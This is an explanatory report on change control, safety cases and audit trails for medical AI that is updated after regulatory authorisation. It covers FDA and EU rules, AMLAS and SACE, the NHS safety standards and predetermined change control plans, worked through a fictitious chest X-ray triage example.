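# Change control, audit trails and traceable decisions for adaptive medical AI

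## Adaptive medical AI and the rules that apply to it

Adaptive medical AI is software that uses artificial intelligence to help diagnose, monitor or treat patients, and that changes after a regulator has authorised it. Most of this software uses machine learning, in which developers train a model on past cases, such as X-rays that radiologists have labelled. Training sets the model's parameters, which are the numbers that turn a new patient's data into an output. Retraining on newer cases changes these parameters. A manufacturer may also change the threshold at which the program raises an alarm, or the steps that prepare an image for the model. After any of these changes, the version used on patients differs from the one the regulator reviewed.

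Medical device law developed around products that change little. In *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a report for the US Congress, the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same in use. If a manufacturer later wants to change the device, the agency generally requires another submission. This approach suits a hip implant better than software that its makers expect to revise throughout its life.

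### When software is a medical device

Whether software is a medical device depends on its purpose. The same kind of neural network can schedule appointments or look for tumours, but only the tumour program needs a device regulator's permission. In the United States, Congress set much of this boundary in the 21st Century Cures Act. According to the Congressional Research Service, the act excludes from the definition of a device software for running a health care facility, for encouraging a healthy lifestyle unrelated to disease, for keeping electronic patient records, and for transferring, storing or displaying certain data. It also excludes some software that advises clinicians if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice. Device software may stand alone or form part of a machine such as a CT scanner.

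The manufacturer of a device must state its intended use, meaning the medical purpose, patients and users for which it seeks permission to sell the device. This statement determines what the evidence has to show. If a program's intended use is to move suspicious X-rays of adults to the front of a radiologist's queue, the manufacturer has no permission to sell it to replace the radiologist or to read children's X-rays, even though the code would run on them.

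Permission to sell, or marketing authorisation, takes different legal forms. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, describes three American routes:

- **510(k) clearance** requires the manufacturer to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, called the predicate.
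- **De Novo classification** is for novel devices of low to moderate risk that have no predicate. It creates a new category, and later devices can then use the 510(k) route within it.
- **Premarket approval** is for high-risk devices and demands direct evidence of safety and effectiveness.

In the European Union, a medical device must carry a CE mark. Unless the device is in the lowest risk class, a notified body, which is an independent certifying organisation, must review it first. According to *A decade of review in global regulation and research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, the lower of the two middle classes. It is class IIb or III if a wrong decision could cause more serious harm.

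American and European rules cover the manufacturer as well as the product. Both require the manufacturer to have a quality management system, which is a documented set of procedures for design, change, records and correction. When software changes, the manufacturer uses this system to record who proposed the new version, how it performed in testing and who approved it. Inspectors can ask to see those records years later.

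The manufacturer is responsible for the design, the evidence, each new version and the required reports of harm to the regulator. The deployer is the hospital or other organisation that uses the system under its own authority. It decides which images the system analyses, who sees the results and what staff do next, and it must keep all this within the intended use. Either party can independently change how well the system works, for example when the manufacturer retrains the model or the hospital buys a different scanner. A hospital that builds a model for its own patients has both roles. Such purely local use needs no regulatory authorisation in the United States or Europe, according to *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* (2026), a survey of products for intensive care.

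### Locked, versioned and continuously learning models

A locked model gives the same output each time it receives the same input. Its parameters do not change with use and stay fixed until the manufacturer releases a new version.

Many manufacturers release new versions. They retrain the model on their own premises, test the result and send out a replacement, which is also locked. In *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026) at the FDA call each round of retraining a modification step. They see an advantage in this approach because each step gives evaluators a definite point at which to test.

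The software in a continuously learning product updates the model automatically from new data, with no human release step. The model may therefore differ from one day to the next, and two hospitals that installed the same product may soon be running different models.

Burgon and colleagues use "adaptive" only for models that change in versions. *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* (2026) uses it for both versioned updates and continuous learning. This broader usage suits a discussion of regulation better, since in both cases the software departs from what the regulator reviewed. The distinction between the two still matters, because how often and how much a model changes determines whether anyone can realistically check it before patients are exposed.

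Marketed devices are generally locked after authorisation, and any later modification is subject to controlled validation, according to *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, October 2026). A review of AI in gynaecological cancer from the same month, *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions* (2026), also finds most deployed systems "effectively" locked. The law is part of the reason. China does not allow a device to learn while in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (2026). *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* (2026) points out that European device law has no explicit provision for self-learning algorithms, which may lead manufacturers to freeze their models. The reform now proposed for that law would not settle the matter, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026). Adaptive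 AI in clinics today is therefore, with few if any exceptions, a series of locked versions.

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices authorised in the United States is the best public count of the field. It held 1,614 entries when Alshahrani copied it on 15 October 2026. The agency had last updated it on 4 September, and the latest decision on it dated from 29 June. *CDRH New* (2026), the FDA's log of changes to its device pages, confirms the update date. Annual authorisations rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025. Radiology accounts for 76.2% of the entries, and 96.2% came through the 510(k) route.

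The figure counts authorisations, so a product whose versions were submitted separately appears more than once. Alshahrani merged these repeats and counted 1,195 distinct devices. About a quarter of the entries are scanners and other imaging equipment that contain AI. The FDA describes the list as incomplete. Its six columns (decision date, submission number, device name, company, review panel and product code) do not show how widely hospitals use a device or whether its model has changed since authorisation.

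### Why manufacturers change a model, and what can go wrong

A hospital keeps changing after a model is locked. New X-ray machines produce images with different contrast, a new trauma unit brings in younger patients with different injuries, and radiographers change how they position people. Drift is the general name for a change over time in the inputs, in the relation between inputs and outcomes, or in the resulting performance. Hospitals also differ from one another. When Afdideh and colleagues compared records from two American hospitals, a statistical test distinguished batches of 100 patients from the two sites almost without error. A model trained on one hospital's patients may therefore receive quite different data at another.

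Burgon and colleagues list the usual triggers for an update: a known change in the input, an observed drop in performance, a large amount of new training data, or better technology. These are all good reasons to retrain, but none guarantees that the retrained model will be better for every patient the old one served.

One danger of retraining is that the model can lose abilities it had. Retraining adjusts the same parameters that hold what the model learned before, so fitting the new cases can make it worse at handling the old ones. Engineers speak of a trade-off between plasticity, the ability to learn something new, and stability, the ability to keep what was already learned. Burgon and colleagues measure stability with a score they call retention, which averages the new model's results on the test sets from all earlier rounds and gives more weight to the recent sets.

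They tested this on X-rays from two public collections. They shifted the mix of patients over four rounds of retraining, each with 1,050 patients for training and 300 for testing, and ran every experiment 25 times. When the mix changed gradually and the whole network could adjust, performance on both new and earlier patients held fairly steady. When they repeated the experiment with all but the last layer frozen, performance on earlier patients again held, but performance on current patients fell from round to round because the network could no longer adapt enough. These were simulations with one modest network and artificially balanced data (half the patients had the disease), so they illustrate the trade-off between retaining old knowledge and adapting to new patients, but don't show how often it harms a marketed device's performance.

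Bad training data can do more damage. Afdideh and colleagues repeatedly retrained a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and tested each version on the same 4,067 patients. The first version had a sensitivity of 0.723, meaning it flagged 72.3% of the patients who had sepsis. Five rounds of retraining on good data from the same hospital raised this to 0.753. When the researchers then mixed records from another site into the training data, sensitivity fell to 0.702, below the first version's level. When they added 25,000 records with corrupted labels and measurements, it fell to 0.428, meaning the program missed more than half of the patients with sepsis.

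The area under the ROC curve, a common summary measure, barely changed despite the collapse, falling from 0.922 for the first version to 0.912 for the ruined one. It measures how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones across all alarm thresholds, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Specificity, the share of patients without sepsis for whom the program correctly raises no alarm, rose from 0.933 to 0.999. The model could still rank patients but had nearly stopped raising alarms. A manufacturer that looked only at the area under the curve could have released it. The researchers introduced these faults deliberately to test a decision procedure, so the experiment shows what corrupted data can do but not how common such corruption is in practice.

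The other danger is that a regulator's decision rests on tests of a particular model, and those results do not carry over to a model with different parameters. The manufacturer can test the new version, but the results are easy to misread if the test data have changed too. In an example from Burgon and colleagues, an old version scores 0.6 on last year's test set and its replacement scores 0.8 on this year's. The model appears to have improved, but if the old version would also have scored 0.8 on this year's set, the new cases were easier and the retraining achieved nothing. To tell whether the model improved, the manufacturer has to run both versions on the same cases.

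### A worked example

As a fictitious example, a program looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. In a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung can no longer fill properly. Because some cases are emergencies, X-rays that the program flags move to the front of the radiologist's queue. The rest wait their turn, and a radiologist still reads every X-ray.

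Real products do similar work. In September 2026, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reported the clearance of a program that detects pneumothorax and several other abnormalities. The fictitious program would fall under an existing American device type, radiological computer-aided triage and notification software. A petition sought to exempt this type and three others from the 510(k) requirement under certain conditions, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The FDA refused in a letter of 1 April 2026. Its reasons included variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

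One hospital uses version 1.0 of the program. It takes 1,000 chest films a month, and 20 of them show a collapsed lung. Version 1.0 has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.90. An average month then looks like this:

| | Collapsed lung | No collapsed lung | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program flags the film | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Program does not flag it | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

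The program flags 18 of the 20 films that show a collapsed lung (0.90 × 20) and misses 2. Of the 980 other films, it correctly leaves 882 unflagged (0.90 × 980) and wrongly flags 98. Although both rates are 0.90, fewer than one in six flags is correct, because films without a collapsed lung are so much more common.

An update can make a model better in one respect and worse in another. In this example, a retrained model with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85 would miss one collapsed lung a month instead of two, but would raise 147 false alarms instead of 98. Whether the hospital should want it depends on how much harm a delayed reading does and how soon radiologists start to ignore a flag that is usually wrong.

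Now suppose the hospital replaces its X-ray machines and false alarms increase. The manufacturer proposes to retrain the model on films from the new machines. It must first establish whether the change needs a new authorisation or whether a predetermined change control plan, which the regulator authorised with the device, already covers it. The manufacturer tests the retrained model against version 1.0 and, if the results are good enough, releases it with a record of the data, code and settings that produced it. It also revises the safety case, the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use in this setting. Once the new version is running, the system logs which version read each film and what it reported, while the manufacturer and hospital monitor the results for drift. If a patient with a collapsed lung then waits too long for a reading, investigators work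 backwards from the log entry for that film to the version that read it, the tests that version passed and the reason for the change.

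## What a clinical safety case must show when the software changes

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that engineers in aerospace, rail, defence and nuclear power already use safety cases to argue from evidence that a system is acceptably safe. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports that the FDA has also asked manufacturers of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs at a controlled rate, to submit safety cases.

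Software updates complicate a safety case because much of its evidence concerns one version. If the manufacturer of the X-ray program replaces version 1.0 with a retrained version 1.1, the old test results do not carry over, but other evidence does, such as the hospital's figures on how quickly radiologists read films. The manufacturer and the hospital have to work out which evidence still applies before version 1.1 goes into use.

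### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts from a claim that could turn out to be false. For the X-ray program, the claim might be that version 1.1 is acceptably safe for moving films with suspected collapsed lungs to the front of the queue at this hospital. The context is the set of conditions under which the claim holds: the patients are adults, the films come from listed models of X-ray machine, and a radiologist reads every film. The argument gives the reasons why the evidence supports the claim, usually by splitting the claim into smaller ones that someone can check. The evidence consists of test reports, logs and reviews.

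Engineers often draw the safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which links each claim to the smaller claims, assumptions and evidence beneath it. When the software changes, an engineer who withdraws a test report can follow the lines upwards to see which claims depended on it.

The safety case must define "acceptably safe" in terms that cover the hospital as well as the model. Suppose the hospital considers it dangerous for a collapsed lung to wait more than four hours for a reading. Radiologists read flagged films at once and 95% of unflagged films within four hours. Version 1.0 misses 2 of the 20 collapsed lungs in an average month. If those two films wait as long as any other unflagged film, the hospital can expect 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 dangerous delays a month, or about one every ten months.

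Suppose the manufacturer and hospital agree to tolerate at most 0.2 dangerous delays a month. The model may then miss up to 4 of the 20 (4 × 0.05 = 0.2), so its sensitivity must be at least 0.80. But if a staff shortage cuts the share of unflagged films read in time to 70%, version 1.0 will lead to 2 × 0.30 = 0.6 dangerous delays a month, three times the limit, even though the software hasn't changed.

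The fixed limit alone isn't enough for an update, because it would let the manufacturer replace a model that misses two collapsed lungs a month with one that misses four. The manufacturer should also argue that version 1.1 is no worse than version 1.0. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists comparative arguments like this one as a distinct type. A safety case for software that changes repeatedly needs both arguments, because if each version may be slightly worse than the last, performance can decline over successive releases until it falls below the limit.

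### Tracing one hazard to its records

A hazard log lists the ways a system could contribute to harm, with the controls and remaining risk for each. One entry for the X-ray program would be "a collapsed lung is missed after an update", meaning that the program fails to flag the film and it waits in the ordinary queue. This could happen for several reasons, and each needs its own control and record:

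- The retrained model is worse at finding some collapsed lungs, for example small ones. The manufacturer runs both versions on the same sequestered test set and breaks the misses down by type of case. The record is a test report that identifies both versions and the data, with acceptance criteria dated before the test.
- The hospital installs the wrong file or the wrong alarm threshold. The installer checks the file's digital fingerprint (a short code computed from its contents) and its settings against the release record, and keeps the result in an installation log.
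- The new version cannot process films from one of the machines and leaves them unflagged. The program marks each such film "not analysed", so that staff don't mistake it for one the program found normal. The records are a test with films from every machine and a running count of unanalysed films.
- Radiologists come to trust the program and let unflagged films wait. The hospital enforces its four-hour limit, and the record is the log of actual reading times.

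A written procedure shows that a control exists, but not that it worked. The hospital could have an excellent policy on reading times and still leave films unread overnight. The test report shows only that the model performed well before release, while the reading times show how quickly films are being read now. To find actual misses, the manufacturer has to compare the program's outputs with the radiologists' final reports, which is possible only if the system recorded which version read each film.

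### The English NHS standards

England's National Health Service (NHS) has two clinical safety standards for health IT systems, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy them. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that under DCB0129 the manufacturer must run a clinical risk management process in proportion to the risk, maintain safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. The officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management, reviews and approves the safety work. DCB0160 requires similar work from deploying organisations such as hospitals.

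The main documents are the hazard log and the clinical safety case report, which sets out the argument and evidence at a given point, such as a release. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* says that a hospital considering a product can ask for the manufacturer's documents and should receive them. The hospital then adds what only it can know. For the X-ray program, that includes how long an unflagged film waits, which the hospital adds to the manufacturer's evidence of how often version 1.1 misses a collapsed lung.

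These duties continue after installation, and either party must apply its risk management process to any modification or update it makes. In a 2024 letter about electronic patient records, a government minister wrote that the standards apply throughout a technology's life, "including version upgrades" (quoted in Digital Health News, *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review*). For version 1.1, the manufacturer would reassess the hazards that retraining could affect and revise its report. The hospital would then check whether its own controls still suit the new version.

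Health bodies have a legal duty only to "have regard to" the standards, which means taking them seriously but leaves some room to depart from them. NHS guidance is stricter with developers, telling them that they cannot put a product on the market if it fails DCB0129. Parliament has since strengthened the underlying law, replacing "have regard to" with "must comply" from 7 July 2025 and allowing the duty to reach IT suppliers from 5 February 2026. NHS England says the weaker duty still applies to the two standards as they stand, though future revisions are likely to use the new powers.

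The current versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 date from 2018, and NHS England is reviewing them. It held 11 focus groups between January and July 2025. All of them wanted clinical risk management to remain mandatory, and all found critical gaps, including in the governance of AI. They also asked for stronger monitoring after installation and clearer consequences for organisations that don't comply. A public consultation followed from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. NHS England says the review is partly meant to make the standards fit better with newer regulation, including the rules for medical devices. This matters for the X-ray program, which already has to satisfy medical device law.

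### AMLAS and SACE

The NHS standards require a safety case but give little help in arguing that a trained model is safe. The best-known method for making that argument is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York. It provides template arguments that a manufacturer fills in with its own evidence. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, which would apply to the X-ray program as follows.

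1. **Scoping.** The manufacturer describes the hospital setting, the X-ray machines and the people who check the output, and decides which safety requirements fall on the model. Because a radiologist reads every film, the model carries less of the burden than it would alone.
2. **Safety requirements.** Engineers translate the clinical requirement into quantities they can measure, as in the step above from "at most 0.2 dangerous delays a month" to "a sensitivity of at least 0.80". They must cover performance and also robustness, which is the ability to cope with somewhat unfamiliar inputs such as a tilted film. Clinical experts can then check that the numbers preserve the original intent.
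3. **Data management.** The manufacturer specifies what data it needs and tests whether it has them. The criteria are relevance (films from the machines in use), completeness (every important type of case), accuracy (correct labels) and balance (enough cases from each group).
4. **Model learning.** Developers train several candidate models, compare them on internal test data and choose one. A development log records their reasons, including why they set the alarm threshold where they did.
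5. **Verification.** Once the developers consider the model fit for release, it faces data they have never seen. The team that collects these data looks for realistic ways to make the model fail.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model in the wider system and test whether it still meets the safety requirements there.

Hawkins and colleagues give two examples of why the data stage deserves attention. In one study, the same model made 30% fewer errors after three eye specialists settled the labels by discussion instead of majority vote. In another, 93.6% of the patients whose data trained a kidney failure model were male, although the model was meant for both sexes.

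AMLAS is useful for planning an update because its stages feed back into each other. If the manufacturer only moves the alarm threshold, the training data are unchanged and most of the work is in stages 4 to 6. If it retrains on films from new machines, it has to return to stage 3 for the data and to stage 1 for the list of permitted machines. A hospital that wants to stop having a radiologist read every film would reopen the case from the beginning, even with an identical model, because the model's share of the safety burden would change.

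AMLAS covers only the machine learning component and takes the safety requirements of the wider system as given. It also concentrates on models that developers train on labelled data before release, so it offers much less help with a continuously learning model. The process is also demanding and produces 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which presents a full AMLAS safety case for a car's pedestrian braking system.

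A companion method, SACE, covers the system around the model. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out its eight stages. The manufacturer defines where and how the system may operate, identifies hazardous scenarios, specifies how the system should behave to avoid them, and derives safety requirements from that specification. It then justifies the design, deals with possible failures, plans for operation outside the intended conditions, and verifies the whole system.

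The plan for operation outside the intended conditions is the most relevant addition for medical AI. Sooner or later someone will send the X-ray program a child's film or a film from an unlisted machine. Under SACE, the manufacturer has to show that the system detects when it is outside its intended conditions and stays safe there, for instance by refusing to analyse the film and alerting staff. But SACE covers only activities before deployment. It gives no method for managing safety during operation and maintenance, although manufacturers following it should consider both in advance.

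### The AI Clinician

The most instructive published attempt to use AMLAS in medicine concerns the AI Clinician, a research system that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for treating sepsis. Its developers trained it on records of past treatment, using reinforcement learning. The algorithm learned which choices led to the greatest reward, defined as survival 90 days after admission to intensive care. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) then examined the system's safety, which earlier work had barely assessed.

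With expert clinicians and the medical literature, they defined four hazardous decisions:

- giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure
- giving the maximum dose of vasopressor to a patient with high blood pressure
- giving no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid in the circulation
- giving the maximum dose of fluid to a patient who has normal blood pressure and has already accumulated a great deal

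They looked for these decisions at 984,269 points in the recorded care of intensive care patients. Doctors had made 21,489 of them, and the AI Clinician would have made 20,079. Across a range of blood pressure thresholds, the system did better than the doctors on three of the four hazards. The difference on the third hazard listed was not statistically significant.

The researchers then retrained the system with a penalty for each hazardous decision, setting the size of the penalty by trial and error. The new version made 18,929 hazardous recommendations, 12% fewer than the doctors. Its estimated overall value fell from 99.5 to 90, on a scale where the doctors' treatment scored about 0. Some fall was expected because the new scoring deducts points for hazardous decisions and the old scoring did not, so the lower score doesn't mean that patients would do worse.

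This is a small but complete chain from hazard to requirement to new version to comparison, but it falls well short of a safety case for clinical use. Festor and colleagues describe the approach as necessary but not sufficient. They did not assess whether patients would fare better, because it is very hard to estimate from old records what would have happened under different treatment. They also left out AMLAS's field testing and its data management, which the system's original publication had partly covered.

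The comparison with doctors is less favourable to the system than it looks, partly because some of the doctors' "hazardous" decisions were probably correct. A doctor may deliberately keep blood pressure high after certain brain haemorrhages, or leave low blood pressure untreated in a dying patient. The researchers tried to exclude patients whose doctors had limited or withdrawn treatment, but expected that some remained. The totals for doctors and for both versions also come from the training data, on which the new version had been trained with penalties to avoid exactly these decisions, so they are weak evidence about new patients. The study compared the system with doctors and set no limit in advance, so it does not show whether 18,929 hazardous recommendations would be acceptable.

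### Keeping the case up to date

AMLAS and SACE help a manufacturer build a safety case before release. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), by Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli, addresses the period after release, using an example from aviation. A safety case depends on assumptions, and operating data can show whether they remain true. The paper's method is a cycle in which engineers identify the assumptions and uncertainties that matter most, monitor data that bear on them, analyse what the data mean for the argument, and respond by changing the system, the argument or both. *ACCESS* (2024) similarly moves some safety assurance from development into operation and uses an assurance case that evolves with the system. Its case study is an underwater vehicle.

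For the X-ray program, the assumptions would include that films come from the listed machines and from adult patients, that radiologists read 95% of unflagged films within four hours, and that sensitivity is at least 0.80. Some of these are much easier to check than others. Each film normally carries data that identify the machine, so software can detect an unlisted machine at once. The hospital has almost 900 unflagged films a month, so it would soon notice if radiologists fell behind.

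Sensitivity is harder to monitor because there are only about 20 collapsed lungs a month. Even if the true sensitivity stays at 0.90, random variation alone will produce four or more misses in about 13% of months, and four is the level the safety case tolerates. A rule that automatically withdrew the program whenever misses went above two or three would often do so when the program had not got worse, while a rule that required certainty could leave a worse model in use for many months. A dynamic safety case therefore still needs people to judge what the data mean.

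*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader safety case that is balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case treats safety alongside other ethical concerns such as privacy and fairness. An integrated case connects these concerns to the arguments about the system and the model, for which SACE and AMLAS are used. A grounded case follows established safety practice, including attention to context and effort proportionate to risk. If version 1.1 found more collapsed lungs overall but fewer in women, a safety case built only on the overall figure would support its release. Under the BIG argument, the manufacturer would have to openly justify the worse detection in women or fix it. The proposal includes worked examples but has not yet been shown to improve decisions in hospitals.

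In practice, a manufacturer and hospital should agree in advance which events reopen the case. For the X-ray program, these would include:

- any change to the model, the alarm threshold, the preparation of images or the software that the program depends on
- a new X-ray machine, a new group of patients or a change in who reads the films and when
- a serious delay, a near miss or a cluster of complaints
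- the discovery of a fault in old evidence, such as wrong labels in the test set
- monitoring results outside the agreed range
- a proposed change to the intended use

Some changes are too gradual to count as an event, so the case also needs a fixed review date. Reopening the case doesn't always require rewriting it. The clinical safety officers identify the claims that the event affects and decide whether the evidence still supports them. If they conclude that nothing needs to change, they should record that decision and their reasons, because an investigator may later need to know whether anyone considered the question. An update that a regulator has approved in advance needs the same review, because the approval settles whether the manufacturer may make the change, but the hospital still has to check its own controls.

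### Do safety cases make patients safer?

The most serious criticism of safety cases is that they invite confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence for that and explain away evidence against it. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* lists this among the criticisms in the literature, along with a lack of guidance on building good arguments, difficulty expressing uncertainty, and dependence on the surrounding regulatory culture.

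In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and that they had treated the work largely as a paper exercise and left many hazards unresolved. A careful safety case would probably have found the fault that caused the fire.

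Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, proportionate to the risk, and written within the organisation that operates the system. AMLAS's hidden verification data, which come from a team whose job is to make the model fail, partly guard against confirmation bias. Both York methods also require a separate argument for trusting key evidence. These measures are sensible, but they work only if the people reviewing the case have the time and authority to reject it, because a manufacturer under pressure to ship version 1.1 can fill in every template and still ask the wrong questions.

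There is little direct evidence on whether safety cases reduce harm. NHS England credits its standards with helping to identify and reduce clinical risks, but gives no figures, and its own focus groups considered the current means of enforcing them insufficient. The AI Clinician study shows that defining hazards can change how a model behaves, but it did not measure harm. A convincing test would compare injuries or delays in similar hospitals with and without good safety cases, but no such comparison appears to exist. Safety cases are still worth having for software that changes, mainly because they make it possible to tell which evidence an update has invalidated. This requires linking each claim to a particular record and deciding in advance what finding would count against it, as shown in the following table for the X-ray program.

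| Claim | Record needed | Finding that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital uses the program only on adult films from listed machines | Hospital's log of patient ages and machine models | Analysed films of children or from an unlisted machine |
| The model's requirements are strict enough to control the hazard | Hazard log and clinicians' review of the requirements | A hazard with no matching requirement, or a wrong assumption about reading times |
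| The data represent the hospital's patients and machines | Data log and report on data quality | A missing patient group or machine, or unreliable labels |
| Version 1.1 has a sensitivity of at least 0.80 and is no worse than version 1.0 | Test report on the sequestered test set | A result that fails an acceptance criterion, overall or in a group chosen beforehand |
| The hospital runs the version that passed the tests | Version record and installation log | A different fingerprint, threshold or setting |
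| Staff can tell when the program has not analysed a film | Test with films from every machine, and a trial with users | Films that the program skipped without a warning |
| Radiologists read at least 95% of unflagged films within four hours | Hospital's log of reading times | A lower percentage, including at night and weekends |
| The program still finds collapsed lungs in daily use | Decision records matched to radiologists' final reports | More misses than chance would explain |
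| The remaining risk is acceptable | Safety case reports for version 1.1, with approval from both clinical safety officers | A report that covers only version 1.0, or a serious hazard still open |

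## How US regulators authorise future updates in advance

A manufacturer that wants to change a device already on the American market must first work out whether the change needs a new submission to the FDA. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the FDA's guidance on planned changes to medical AI, explains the two regulations that decide this. For devices cleared through the 510(k) route, such as the X-ray program, 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3) requires a new submission if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness or is a major change to the intended use. For high-risk devices with premarket approval, 21 CFR 814.39(a) is stricter and, with some exceptions, requires a submission for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, even slightly.

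The manufacturer itself decides whether a change needs a submission to the FDA, with help from other FDA guidance. If it concludes that none is needed, it records the change in its quality management system. The holder of a premarket approval also reports such changes to the FDA periodically.

A change meant as an improvement can still need a new 510(k) submission, because the rule depends on what the change could do. If the manufacturer retrains the X-ray program to reduce false alarms, the new version may also miss collapsed lungs that version 1.0 found, so by default it needs a new submission. Correcting a spelling mistake in the help pages does not need one. A manufacturer that retrained the program four times a year might have to make four submissions a year, each repeating much of the same material.

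A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a manufacturer avoid this repetition. The manufacturer describes in advance which changes it intends to make, how it will make and test them, and what results a new version must reach. The FDA reviews this plan together with the device. If it authorises both, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without another submission, as long as it follows the plan.

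### From a discussion paper to a statute

The FDA had occasionally approved methods in this way before. FDA staff gave two precedents in the webinar *Draft Guidance* (2024). A manufacturer can generally extend a product's expiry date without a new 510(k) if it uses the test method that the agency reviewed in the original submission. The maker of a laboratory test can add certain instruments for running the test after assessing the risks and checking the results.

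In April 2019 the agency proposed something similar for machine learning in a discussion paper, which introduced the term "predetermined change control plan" and included 18 questions for the public. In January 2021 the agency confirmed in an action plan that it would develop the idea. On 29 December 2022 Congress gave such plans an explicit legal basis by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under this section, a change that would otherwise need a new 510(k) or a supplement to a premarket approval does not need one if it is consistent with an authorised plan. The section covers every type of device, with or without AI, and the FDA could apply it without first writing regulations or guidance.

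The agency published draft guidance for AI devices in April 2023 and the final version on 4 December 2024. In *Small Change*, Baumhardt (2025), a regulatory expert at a law firm, found few differences between the two. The most noticeable was that the final version covers AI in general, while the draft covered only machine learning.

The FDA reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. The agency's page for the reissue, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), describes the same three-part plan and three routes to market as the December text, and doesn't list any changes. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes a decision flowchart, example scenarios and rules on labelling and quality systems, all of which are also in the December text. In February 2026, an international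 standard, ISO 13485, replaced most of the old American requirements for quality systems, so the section numbers that the December text cites for them are out of date.

A separate draft, the FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), would extend similar recommendations to devices without AI. It was still a draft in May 2026.

Section 515C is binding law. The FDA wrote the guidance as advice on how to satisfy it, and manufacturers may propose another approach. They also don't need a plan. Agency staff stressed in another FDA webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), that a manufacturer can continue to submit each significant change separately.

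### How the FDA authorises a plan

The manufacturer includes the plan as a separate section of its application to market the device. The FDA has to be satisfied with the device as it stands and with each change in the plan. For a 510(k) device, the FDA must judge that the device would remain substantially equivalent to its predicate after the changes. The manufacturer can discuss a draft plan with the agency beforehand, but doing so doesn't authorise anything.

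If the manufacturer can't resolve problems the FDA finds with the plan, the FDA may still authorise the device once the manufacturer withdraws the plan. An ambitious plan therefore won't necessarily prevent authorisation, although a long argument over it may delay the decision.

The FDA will not check each later version before release, so much depends on the manufacturer's quality management system. The agency must refuse a plan for a premarket approval device if the manufacturer's methods or facilities don't meet the quality rules. For a 510(k) device, it may withhold clearance only if there is a substantial likelihood that the failure to comply could present a serious risk to health. Baumhardt wonders whether the agency will start to reject plans from manufacturers with a poor record of controlling design changes. That would be reasonable, since a plan relies on the manufacturer's ability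 to control them.

### The description of modifications

A plan has three parts: a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. In the description, the manufacturer lists each change it intends to make, the reason for it and the performance that the changed device should reach. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes, each of which the manufacturer can test. It gives three types that may be suitable:

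- **Better performance on the same kind of data.** In one of the agency's hypothetical examples, the maker of a patient monitor retrains its model to raise fewer false alarms, while sensitivity stays within a fixed margin of the original.
- **New inputs or compatible equipment.** This includes new makes of scanner, new operating systems and limited additions to the data, such as the patient's age. In another example, a program that analyses skin lesions is extended to any smartphone or tablet whose camera meets a minimum specification.
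- **Use in a particular group within the authorised population.** A manufacturer might retrain a program that recommends ventilator settings for patients with one disorder, once it has enough data on them.

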